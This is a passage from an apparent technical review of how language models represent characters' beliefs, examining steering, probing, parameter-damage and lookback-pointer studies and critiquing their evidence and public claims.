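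Steering raised the share of pairs that LLaVA-Next-Video answered correctly from 0.8% to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. For Qwen2-VL after steering, Li and colleagues report 60.4% on true beliefs, 97.4% on false beliefs and 31.2% on both. The first two scores would require at least 57.8% on both, so at least one of the three must be wrong or use a different scoring rule.

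In tests of unsteered models given only text, Llama 3.3 70B answered every false-belief question correctly and every true-belief question incorrectly. Mistral had the opposite bias and tended to answer according to the actual situation, but Llama's answers were no more sensitive than Mistral's to what the character saw.

In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. They tried to read each person's priorities from the residual streams of LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes got both people's priorities right in at most 5% of conversations. A second language model, trained to answer questions about the first one's internal vectors, did so in 46% with the 8-billion-parameter model. The vectors evidently contain more information than the linear probes could extract,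 but the second model may also have worked out some of the answers itself. Priorities are also closer to desires than to beliefs.

Jafari and colleagues also checked whether the answers were consistent. On a set of conversations in which some people miss part of what others say, the trained reader answered all the related questions about a piece of information correctly in only 16% of cases, compared with about 88% for humans. Single correct readings can therefore overstate how well a model tracks who knows what.

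### Whose view is the observer's?

Zhu and colleagues take the observer's label to reflect the model's own belief, and Bortoletto and colleagues call the two labels beliefs of "self" and "others". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise concludes from Zhu and colleagues' results that models can recognize that someone else's belief differs from their own. This interpretation has a reasonable basis. The model has read the whole story, so any view it has about the milk should match the observer's.

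But the label records what is true in the story, and the model could track that without believing it. Nobody asked the model for its own view or tested whether it would rely on the information for any purpose of its own.

A probe may be able to predict this label without the story. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the change is usually for the worse, as when a monkey eats the ripe mangoes, a cat crushes the tomatoes, or a power cut turns off a projector. A probe that recognised statements about damage or loss would often predict the observer's label correctly. This could explain why the label is readable in the first layers of most of Bortoletto and colleagues' models, and at 95% accuracy in a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. Giving the model the statements without the stories would test this explanation.

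In the sample prompts that Bortoletto and colleagues print, the statement begins with "Noor believes". If Noor didn't see the oat milk being replaced with almond milk, "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" is true, but the observer's label is "false" because the pitcher contains almond milk. A probe that predicts this label from such a prompt can't be detecting whether the model accepts the sentence as true.

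Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studies a model's own beliefs more directly. Smolin infers a single number from a model's outputs, treats it as the model's degree of belief, and tests whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. In highly capable models, the predictions are good enough that Smolin considers it useful to describe the models as having beliefs. Whether that is enough for belief is a philosophical question, but unlike the probes on Noor's story, the method at least tests whether something belief-like guides the model's behaviour across situations.

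### Beliefs or outdated records

The case doesn't pass the specificity test, mainly because nobody ran the comparisons the test requires. Zhu and colleagues gave the steered Mistral a general knowledge test, MMLU, and its score hardly changed, from 57.5% before steering to 57.7% after. So steering leaves unrelated abilities intact, but general knowledge questions don't have the structure of a false-belief story. In other models, Sahin and colleagues found a similar pattern of heads for false beliefs and outdated photographs.

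Chulo and Joshi's *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) provides some evidence that steering can alter more than beliefs. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with Bortoletto and colleagues' method, and its accuracy on Forward Belief questions rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Among the 45 kinds of mental activity they probed, readings rose for perceiving and valuing emotions and fell for questioning. Chulo and Joshi attribute the improved accuracy to emotional understanding. Another possibility is that the steering changed many properties at once, which Harding's check is meant to detect.

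A researcher could test whether the heads are specific to beliefs by adding a photograph to Noor's story. Suppose Noor photographs a label reading "oat milk" on the pitcher, and the coworker then changes both the milk and the label. The researcher could apply the probes trained on Noor's beliefs to statements about what the photograph shows, then steer the same heads while the model answers questions about the photograph. If the probes and the steering worked as well as they do for Noor's beliefs, the heads would fail the test.

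## Damaging the query and key matrices

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) overwrote a tiny share of the learned parameters in 15 language models, rather than steering the outputs of heads. Thirteen of the models then did clearly worse on theory-of-mind tests. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to damaged query and key matrices, which changed where the models attended. The study came out as a preprint in April 2025 and in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that August, under the title *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*.

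### Finding the sensitive parameters

Wu and colleagues looked for parameters that matter for stories about beliefs but not for language in general. They wrote stories modelled on Michal Kosinski's false-belief tests and measured how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter. The loss is high when the model gives the right next token a low probability. For each story, they calculated the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes when the parameter changes. They averaged the squared gradients to get the parameter's sensitivity.

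If a parameter's gradients on two stories are 0.3 and −0.4, its sensitivity is the average of their squares, (0.09 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.125. A plain average would be −0.05, because the gradients nearly cancel. In a fully trained model, the plain average is close to zero for every parameter, while the average of the squares approximates how sharply the loss rises when the parameter moves away from its trained value. Wu and colleagues used only the loss at the last token, where the model gives its answer.

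The researchers listed the most sensitive parameters in each matrix. Overwriting all of them also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they made a second list using web text and removed from the first list any parameter that appeared on both. They replaced each parameter still on the first list with the average of the unlisted parameters in its matrix. For Llama-3-8B, each list contained the top 3 parameters in every 100,000, so they overwrote fewer than 240,000 of the model's 8 billion.

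The subtraction can miss parameters that clearly matter for general language. Both lists have the same cutoff, so a parameter that ranks fourth in 100,000 for web text isn't removed. Much web text is also predictable from nearby words, while the last word of a story may depend on several earlier sentences. The final list could therefore include parameters that matter for any question about a text. In *Sparsity and Scaling*, a seminar talk given after the journal publication, Wu described the aim as isolating parameters exclusive to theory-of-mind reasoning, which this method can't guarantee.

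Wu and colleagues overwrote parameters in seven kinds of matrix, including the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices. They emphasise the query and key matrices because the parameters they overwrote there were notably larger. They don't report a run that damaged only those two.

### Which answers got worse

Kosinski's tests include two kinds of false-belief story. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. In the other, James puts his keys in a drawer and Linda moves them while he is out. Six variants give the character a true belief, for example because the label is right, someone tells Sam what is in the bag, or James watches Linda move the keys. Wu and colleagues averaged all eight scores, so false-belief stories make up only a quarter of the scores behind their main result. The published scores can be averaged separately.

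| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | All eight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.1 → 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 60.8 → 51.7 | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 38.3 → 38.1 | 7.5 → 8.2 |
| Average of the 14 models with rotary encoding | 40.9 → 32.2 | 62.7 → 50.0 | 57.2 → 45.6 | 9.8 → 10.7 |
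| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.8 → 7.7 |

A model that lost track of beliefs but still followed events should fail the false-belief stories and keep its scores on the others, which it can answer from the facts alone. Llama-3-8B comes closest to this pattern. But in 9 of the 14 models with rotary encoding, true-belief scores fell by more points than false-belief scores. The average true-belief and false-belief scores each fell by about a fifth of their starting levels.

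Some false-belief scores rose. On the mislabelled bag, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 87.5 to 96.0 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 18.5 to 54.5. But in the version where someone tells Sam what is in the bag, Llama's score fell from 89.5 to 66.5 and Qwen's from 77.0 to 40.0, so the gains probably don't reflect better reasoning about Sam. Both models seem to have leaned towards the label whatever Sam knew, much as DeepSeek leaned towards the original state after Zhu and colleagues' steering.

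Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 is like choosing among six equally likely tokens. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose by more than a fifth, although Wu and colleagues call the increases marginal. After the damage, its perplexity and theory-of-mind average were similar to those of the undamaged Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model that scored 7.8 and 50.6. A general loss of ability could explain much of Llama-3-8B's decline. It is a poorer explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average fell from 60.6 to 50.9 while its perplexity rose only from 6.3 to 6.4.

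Most models also did worse on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which Zhu and colleagues' steering had barely changed scores. The largest losses were in subjects such as business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios, while scores in global facts and high school mathematics changed little or improved. Wu and colleagues consider the first group closer to theory of mind. That can be argued for moral scenarios, but recognising a logical fallacy doesn't require knowing what anyone believes.

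Most of the damaged models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. Wu and colleagues use this task to measure whether a model can locate information by its position, but their score is the share of the original tokens that appear anywhere in the output. A model that repeated every word in reverse order would get a perfect score, because the score measures only whether words are missing.

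### The worst of 25 settings

For each model, Wu and colleagues tried 25 list sizes, from 2 to 50 parameters per million, and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind average most. Choosing the lowest of many scores exaggerates the effect when scores vary by chance. Repeating each experiment five times, as they did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even the most damaging list size hardly lowered the average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

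Overwriting randomly chosen parameters had virtually no effect at any list size, so selection can't account for the whole decline. But random parameters are a weak comparison because most parameters in a matrix are probably already close to its average, so replacing them with the average changes little. The parameters on Wu and colleagues' lists included large ones. A fairer control would overwrite parameters that are just as sensitive to another kind of question about a text, such as what an old photograph shows.

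### Rotary position encoding

Most newer models, including Llama and Qwen, encode position by rotating the queries and keys, a method called rotary position encoding (RoPE), whereas the original transformer added position vectors. A head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angle between a query's arrow and a key's arrow then changes only with the distance between the two tokens. The arrows' dot product equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of that angle, so it also changes only with the distance. Adding the dot products of all the pairs gives the full dot product of query and key.

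The pairs turn at different speeds. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, 2024). The table shows the dot product of two arrows of length 1 that point the same way before rotation.

| Distance between the tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair |
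|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |

A head can use fast pairs to pick out the previous token, because moving by even one token changes the attention score a lot. Slow pairs barely change with distance, so they are better for finding a word by its content. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that attend purely by position and rely on the fastest pairs. Overall, though, the model's queries and keys have their largest entries in slow pairs.

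In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) tested this division of labour on lists of 256 people and their favourite colours. They swapped blocks of the list and checked whether attention stayed in the same place or followed the words. In models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, attention based on slow pairs tended to follow the words, while attention based on moderately fast pairs tended to stay in place.

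Wu and colleagues found that the sensitive parameters cluster around the dimension pairs where queries and keys have their largest entries, roughly pairs 39 and 40 of 64 in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the damage disrupts positional encoding. But at Llama 3's settings, pair 40 rotates by only about 0.0003 radians per token, or 2 degrees over a story of 150 tokens, so it carries hardly any information about position in a short story. The damage is more likely to have disrupted how queries and keys match on content.

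*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) supports this interpretation. The researchers replaced the unusually large entries of queries and keys, which also sit in slow pairs, while models read their prompts. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 77% to 4%. Its accuracy at finding a short passkey in meaningless text fell from 100% to 9%, and at classifying film reviews from 95% to 11%. Guessing would get about half the reviews right, so the damaged model probably often gave no usable answer. Its accuracy on questions about which country a city is in, which it can answer from memory, fell only from 99% to 88%. Replacing other entries made almost no difference. The large entries therefore seem to matter for using almost any information in a prompt, including information about beliefs.

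### From angles to attention sinks

According to Wu and colleagues, the damage rotates the first token's key away from the queries. This lowers the first token's attention scores and weakens its role as an attention sink. Other tokens then receive attention they shouldn't, and the model's answers get worse.

They report average lengths and angles for queries and keys. Multiplying the lengths by the cosine of the angle gives approximate dot products.

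| | Before the damage | After the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between queries and the first token's key | 66.5° | 69.2° |
| Approximate dot product | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| Angle between queries and other tokens' keys | 96.8° | 95.2° |
| Approximate dot product | −34.5 | −25.7 |

The first token loses some of its advantage, but about two thirds of the change comes from the other tokens. Their keys are over five times as long as the first token's, so a small change of angle has a large effect. Wu and colleagues treat the other tokens' contribution as negligible.

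They also argue that the damage overwhelms the positional information, because it changes the first token's angle by 2.8 degrees, while rotary encoding changes it by only 0.1. For the other tokens, however, rotary encoding changes the angle by 3.5 degrees, and the damage reverses less than half of that. They write that rotary encoding brings the queries closer to the first token's key, but they measured a slight increase in the angle.

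The measurements cover only queries whose attention sink had shifted, so the average effect over all queries is probably smaller. Wu and colleagues count any change in attention weight above 0.01 as a shift, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 would qualify. By this standard, more than 30% of the sinks in layer 10 shifted. In their example, the opening of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" moved some of its attention to commas. They don't show a comparable shift in a story about beliefs.

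No experiment tests the last causal step, whether the shifted attention leads to the wrong answers. Elhage and colleagues' technique of freezing attention patterns could do so. If the damaged model answered correctly again with the undamaged model's attention patterns, the change in attention weights would explain the errors. If it kept making the same errors, the damage to the value matrices or feed-forward networks would be a better explanation.

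### One model without rotary encoding

Jamba's average rose from 61.8 to 63.4, and none of the 25 settings lowered it. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that models without rotary encoding handle theory of mind differently. But Jamba is also the only one of the 15 models that combines attention with Mamba, a different way of passing information along a text, and this could explain its result instead. A better comparison would use two transformers that differ only in their position encoding. Barbero and colleagues trained such models with 2 billion parameters, though models of that size may do too poorly on false-belief tests to be informative.

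### A narrower claim

Wu and colleagues' results support the idea that answers about beliefs depend on precise matching between query and key vectors. In the story about James, the drawer and the cabinet are both mentioned repeatedly, and the model has to connect James with the place where he last saw the keys. A head that matches the wrong mention could deliver the wrong place even if the rest of the model works normally. This would explain why a small amount of damage can do so much harm, and why Llama-3-8B lost more on false beliefs than on true ones. Prakash and colleagues' work on how models retrieve beliefs gives independent reason to think this matching matters.

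The matching may well involve position, since what James knows depends on the order of events. If Linda moves the keys before he leaves, he may see her do it. But the slow pairs and the repetition scores give little reason to think that the damage specifically impaired the model's ability to track order.

### The public claims

In *Mind Readers* (2025), a Stevens Institute of Technology press release about the study, co-author Denghui Zhang said that models use patterns for tracking words "to form internal “beliefs” and make social inferences". Neuroscience News ran the headline "AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs", without quotation marks around "Beliefs". Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, wrote that the capacity for social reasoning "originates" in these parameters. Petrova also took the fact that random damage was harmless as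 a sign that these parameters have a specialised function.

The experiment doesn't isolate a character's belief or a belief held by the model. The parameters are the same whether James thinks the keys are in the drawer or in the cabinet, so they can't by themselves record which he believes. Wu and colleagues didn't look for an attention weight or other activation that varies with a character's belief, and they didn't test whether the model has beliefs of its own. A loss of ability after damage also doesn't show where the ability originates, because the damaged part may be necessary for the ability without being its source.

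In the seminar talk, Wu warned that compressing a model could accidentally destroy its "social circuits". Compression can also harm abilities unrelated to social reasoning. When Jin and colleagues compressed Llama-3-8B with a method that doesn't protect the large entries in queries and keys, its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to about three quarters of the original level, while its recall of facts was largely preserved.

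## Pointers that retrieve what a character believes

Wu and colleagues damaged query and key matrices, and the results suggested that answers about beliefs depend on precise matches between queries and keys. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, which Prakash and colleagues published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, identifies what is matched. It traces layer by layer how a model looks up the word for what a character believes.

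### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash and colleagues designed their set of stories, CausalToM, so that they can change one detail without making the rest incoherent. In their main example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee". If the question is what Bob believes it contains, the right answer is "unknown", because nothing in the story suggests that he saw Carla fill it.

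The prompt states that characters form beliefs only from what they do or see, and that the answer is "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container, so the model doesn't have to infer how people come to believe things. The stories also contain no false beliefs. Each container gets one drink and keeps it, so a character either knows what is in it or has no idea.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model Prakash and colleagues studied most closely, answered 95% of these questions correctly, and 92% when the story also said who could see whom. The much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% and 9% correctly. The experiments used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly, so the results explain little about its errors.

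### Ordering IDs

As the model processes the story, it gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks the item as the first or second of its kind. The ID is a component of the token's residual-stream vector. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. The ID doesn't depend on the character's name, so if the story had begun with Carla, she would have the first character's ID.

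The idea comes from research on binding, which is how a model tracks which things in a text belong together. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models attach matching "binding IDs" to an entity and its attribute, such as a cup and its colour. In 2024, Qin Dai and colleagues located ordering IDs in a small part of the vectors. By editing that part, they could change which attribute a model assigned to which entity. Prakash and colleagues also build on their own earlier study, which found a step similar to the last one described below. None of this earlier work was about beliefs.

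### Addresses, pointers and payloads

The model uses the IDs in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where one half of a numbered ticket goes on the coat and the owner keeps the other half. The attendant can then find the coat by matching the numbers, without needing a description of it.

In a lookback, the model copies an ID to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, where it is stored alongside the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the payload will be used. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, and the head's key matrix turns the address into a key. Because the two copies match, the query and key have a large dot product, and the head attends to the earlier token. The head then carries the payload to the later token through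 its values.

In an invented example of the match, the four entries of each vector stand for the first character, the second character, the first container and the second container. The key at "beer" is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and the key at "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1).

| Question about | Query | Score for "beer" | Score for "coffee" | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the bottle | (4, 0, 4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
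| Carla and the cup | (0, 4, 0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Bob and the cup | (4, 0, 0, 4) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The weights would be the same if Carla had poured tea. In the last row, each address matches half of the query, so attention is evenly split and something else must produce the answer "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' published pseudocode doesn't cover this case, because it has a branch for a match with each address but none for a failed match.

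### From layer 20 to layer 56

Answering the question takes two lookbacks. The binding lookback uses the character and the container to find the ID of the right drink, and the answer lookback then uses that ID to find the word for that drink. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the steps overlap slightly.

| Layers | Tokens | What the vectors hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers in the story | The IDs of the characters and containers |
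| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Address: the IDs of the character and container. Payload: the ID of the drink |
| By 34 | The question, then the last token | Pointer: the IDs of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ID of the right drink, which is the pointer for the answer lookback |
| 52–56 | Last token | Attention retrieves the word |
| After 56 | Last token | The word, such as "coffee" |

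These ranges come from interchange interventions. Most of them mark the layers where replacing a vector changes the answer as predicted. In earlier layers, the information has not yet reached the token. In later layers, the model has already read it, so replacing the vector has no effect.

### An answer that is wrong in both stories

An interchange intervention copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another to test a specific hypothesis about what the vector holds. Researchers first write down the steps they think the model follows. They choose two stories and work out how the answer to the first would change if one step used information from the second. Then they copy the vector from the second story's run into the first's, one layer at a time, and check at which layers the model gives the predicted answer.

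To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues paired the story of Bob's beer and Carla's coffee with one in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with water. Both stories end by asking what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee" in the first and "tea" in the second. The researchers copied the vector at the last token, a colon, from the tea story into the coffee story.

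| What the copied vector might hold | Predicted answer | Where the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to Carla and the cup by name | Coffee | |
| A reference to the first drink | Beer | Layers 34–52 |
| The word "tea" | Tea | After layer 56 |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, and the word doesn't occur in the tea story, so the copied vector can't have carried it over. A reference to Carla or the cup by name would have produced "coffee". The result makes sense if the vector means "the first drink", which is tea in one story and beer in the other. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this answer so regularly.

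Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. Prakash and colleagues measure the share of pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. After layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases. They describe the switch to "beer" as consistent at every layer from 34 to 52. Even with a perfect score on 80 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%, and the result applies only to stories of the same kind.

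Prakash and colleagues also repeated the swap with only a small part of the vector. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that 9 of the vector's 8,192 dimensions were enough for the pointer and 30 for the word. The pointer is therefore a small component, and they can replace it while leaving nearly everything else unchanged.

One weakness of the design is that beer is the only other drink in the story, so a signal that meant "the other one" would also produce it. Sahin and colleagues report a similar problem in their own stories, where having two possible locations makes it hard to distinguish a pointer from a simple bias in the queries. Stories with three or more options provide a better test.

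### Swapping the addresses

To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues paired the story with a version with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the other version. Because the words matched, this changed only the information about order. When they made the replacement between layers 33 and 38, the answer about Carla's cup changed from "coffee" to "beer". The question still pointed to the second character and the second container, but the address for that pair was now at "beer".

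They then reversed the IDs at their source, the names and the containers. This changes the address and the pointer together, so the two should still match and the answer should stay "coffee", which it did. When they held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer became "beer". Together, these results are good evidence that the address and the pointer are copies of the same information.

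Another experiment shows that the character matters as well as the container. It started with a question whose answer is "unknown" because it asks what one character believes is in the other's container. Changing only the character's ID made the answer the name of a drink. A model that looked up only the container would not respond this way.

### What one character saw another do

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob now knows about the coffee, so the answer to what he believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback, the visibility lookback, produces this change. In their account, the model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. The payload adds what Carla knows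 to what Bob knows.

Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of stories that differ in whether one character can see the other's actions. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, only copying both sets together worked. The researchers think that copying just one set in these layers leaves an address and a pointer that don't match.

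This is weaker evidence than the swap that produced "beer". In a GPT-style model, a sentence can affect the answer only through its own tokens and later ones, so replacing all of those should carry the effect over however the model works. The gap between layers 24 and 31 is more informative, but it could also arise if the information moved gradually and neither place held enough of it.

Prakash and colleagues are also unsure what the payload is. Their interventions worked less well when they blocked the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, and they speculate that this sentence collects the ordering ID of the character being watched. The stories have only two characters, so the one being watched is always the other one, and these stories can't show whether the speculation is right.

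### Other models and longer lists

Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from a different family, and found the same sequence of steps in both. They replaced only whole vectors in these models, so the results don't show whether the pointers are equally compact there.

They also tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models could answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none answered reliably when the story said who could see whom. In the simpler version, Qwen2.5-14B used the same two lookbacks. This result partly addresses the worry about "the other one", since a story with three drinks has two others.

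The researchers call their evidence from BigToM, the test with Noor and the milk, preliminary because its stories don't allow all the swaps. In one experiment, they copied the last token's vector from a story whose answer was the first of two possible states into Noor's story, where the right answer was "almond milk". The model answered "oat milk" when they did this in layers 33 to 51, nearly the same range as in CausalToM.

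BigToM includes false beliefs, which makes this result valuable, but the pointer's meaning is ambiguous. Oat milk is both the first milk in Noor's story and the milk from before the swap, so the pointer could mean "first" or "before the change". The pointers also occupied different parts of the vector in BigToM and CausalToM, so someone who learned to read them in one set of stories would need further work to read them in the other.

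References by order also become less reliable in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of facts such as who loves which food. In lists of 20, references by order worked well for the first and last items, but in one model they accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The models also used references by name and direct references to the answer word. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in the middle of lists. In a novel with dozens of characters, a model would probably need more than ordering IDs to find what one of them believes.

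*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) provides independent evidence for pointers based on order. Zhou measured how a model's vector changes when the question moves from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding such an average to the vector in a new list of four facts made the model answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did. A signal for "the other one" couldn't explain these results, because there were four options.

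Zhou also found that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The vectors for questions about people like Carol were closer to the pattern for the second fact in at least 96% of cases. Both ways of counting give the same result in the basic story about Bob and Carla.

### Is this only variable binding?

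The facts in Zhou's task are about eating, and those in *Mixing Mechanisms* include who loves what. Neither task requires the model to consider what anyone believes, yet the models use similar pointers. One could therefore object that Prakash and colleagues discovered how models look up any stated fact, and that the word "believe" in the question makes no difference. This objection is more serious because Sahin and colleagues found that models use much of the same machinery for false beliefs, outdated photographs and copied variables in computer code.

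A defender can reply that binding meets the requirements for attributing a belief. To represent Carla's belief, a model must connect her with the claim that the cup contains coffee and be able to find that claim when someone asks about her. The binding lookback does both. The model can use the same operation for other purposes and still represent beliefs with it, just as people can use one memory for both beliefs and shopping lists.

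The reply shows that the model has something necessary for attributing a belief, but not that this is sufficient. The model connects Carla, the cup and the coffee because she filled the cup, and it needs the same connection to say what she poured. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes the believer in Prakash and colleagues' account as one component of the address, but nothing in the address marks the connection as a belief.

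Unlike other connections, a person's beliefs depend on what the person has done, seen or heard, and they can stay the same when the facts change. In CausalToM, the visibility lookback has to handle this dependence, and it is the least certain part of the account. CausalToM doesn't test whether beliefs stay the same when the facts change, because no drink changes. The evidence is therefore strongest for the steps that beliefs share with other facts.

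In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied cases where belief and reality conflict. A typical text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. They found that one component of the vector at the end of the question determines which colour the model reports. When they copied this component from a text about a different object and colour, the answer switched between the believed and the real colour every time. Like "beer" in the earlier experiment, the answer came from the text that received the copy, never from the text that supplied it.

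In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, removing the component that selects the belief reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero. A model can therefore have an internal switch between what someone believes and what is true. The switch seems to separate different versions of events more generally, because Steele and colleagues found in their companion paper that a component trained to control belief also worked for fictional and counterfactual contexts. They suggest that the switch may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they altered the residual stream and did not test how queries match keys.

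Two further experiments would make the comparison more direct. In the first, a researcher could ask what Carla poured into the cup and copy the pointer into a run where the question is what someone believes. If it worked as well as a pointer from another belief question, the pointer would not be specific to belief. The second experiment would use characters who have different beliefs about the same object. Suppose Bob fills the cup with beer and leaves, and Carla then replaces the beer with coffee. The cup alone would no longer determine the answer, so the model would have to use the character to choose between the two drinks.

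### What the weights select and what the vectors carry

In the answer lookback, the attention weights select a position in the story, and the residual stream at that position supplies the word. Heavy attention to "coffee" on a heat map might therefore be a good guide to the model's answer, even though the weights don't contain the word.

The selection also depends on content, because the pointer that guides it is the payload of the binding lookback. The lookup therefore requires both the attention weights and the content they move.

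Prakash and colleagues mostly replaced residual-stream vectors and didn't set individual attention weights, so their evidence about the weights is indirect. The rule that tokens attend only backwards strengthens this evidence, because replacing the vector at the last token left the keys and values at all earlier tokens unchanged. "Beer" could then reach the answer only if the heads at the last token changed their attention weights, or if they were already collecting information about both drinks and a feed-forward network at the last token now selected between them.

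Freezing the attention patterns during the swap would distinguish these explanations. If that made "beer" disappear, the change in attention weights would be necessary to produce it. Prakash and colleagues found heads in later layers whose query matrices read from the part of the vector that holds the pointer, which fits the first explanation. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) add support from other models, locating binding information in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In a much simpler one-head model, exchanging the matching parts of two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other.

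Models can also select the wrong evidence when beliefs are nested, as in what Bob thinks Carla believes. CausalToM doesn't include such questions, but *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on them. When a model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event made the right answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Many wrong answers were correct for a simpler question, such as what Carla believes, and these usually depended on the paragraph relevant to that question. But hiding a paragraph removes its content as well as any attention to it, so these results can't show whether the errors began with a faulty pointer.

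## The same heads for false beliefs, old photographs and copied variables

To answer a question about the belief of a character who missed a change, a model has to retrieve the old version of the facts instead of the current one. Questions about an old photograph or a copied list in a computer program require the same choice. In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues reported that the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct uses many of the same attention heads in all three cases. They also measured attention weights directly, which most studies of beliefs inside language models have not done.

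### A food truck, a photograph and a Python list

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob, its owner, drives it to Juniper Lane. Sahin and colleagues wrote one version in which Alice leaves before he moves it and one in which she watches. They also wrote matching texts about a photograph of the truck and about a list in the programming language Python.

| | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
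|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away, then Bob moves the truck | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives away | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture, then Bob moves the truck | Bob moves the truck, then a photographer takes a picture | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Code | The program copies list a and calls the copy b, then changes an entry of a | The program makes b a second name for list a, then changes an entry of a | What is that entry in b? |

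In Python, later changes to a list don't affect a copy of it. If `b` is just another name for the list `a`, however, a change to `a` also appears under `b`. The right answer is therefore the old value in the out-of-date versions and the new value in the others.

The researchers say that a belief, a photograph or a list has diverged when it keeps its old value after the original changes. They also used two other plots. In one, Alice dyes her hair, and her friend Jennifer may or may not hear about it. In the photograph version, the question is about the picture on Alice's ID card. In the other plot, a librarian moves a book to a different section.

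### Patching one head at a time

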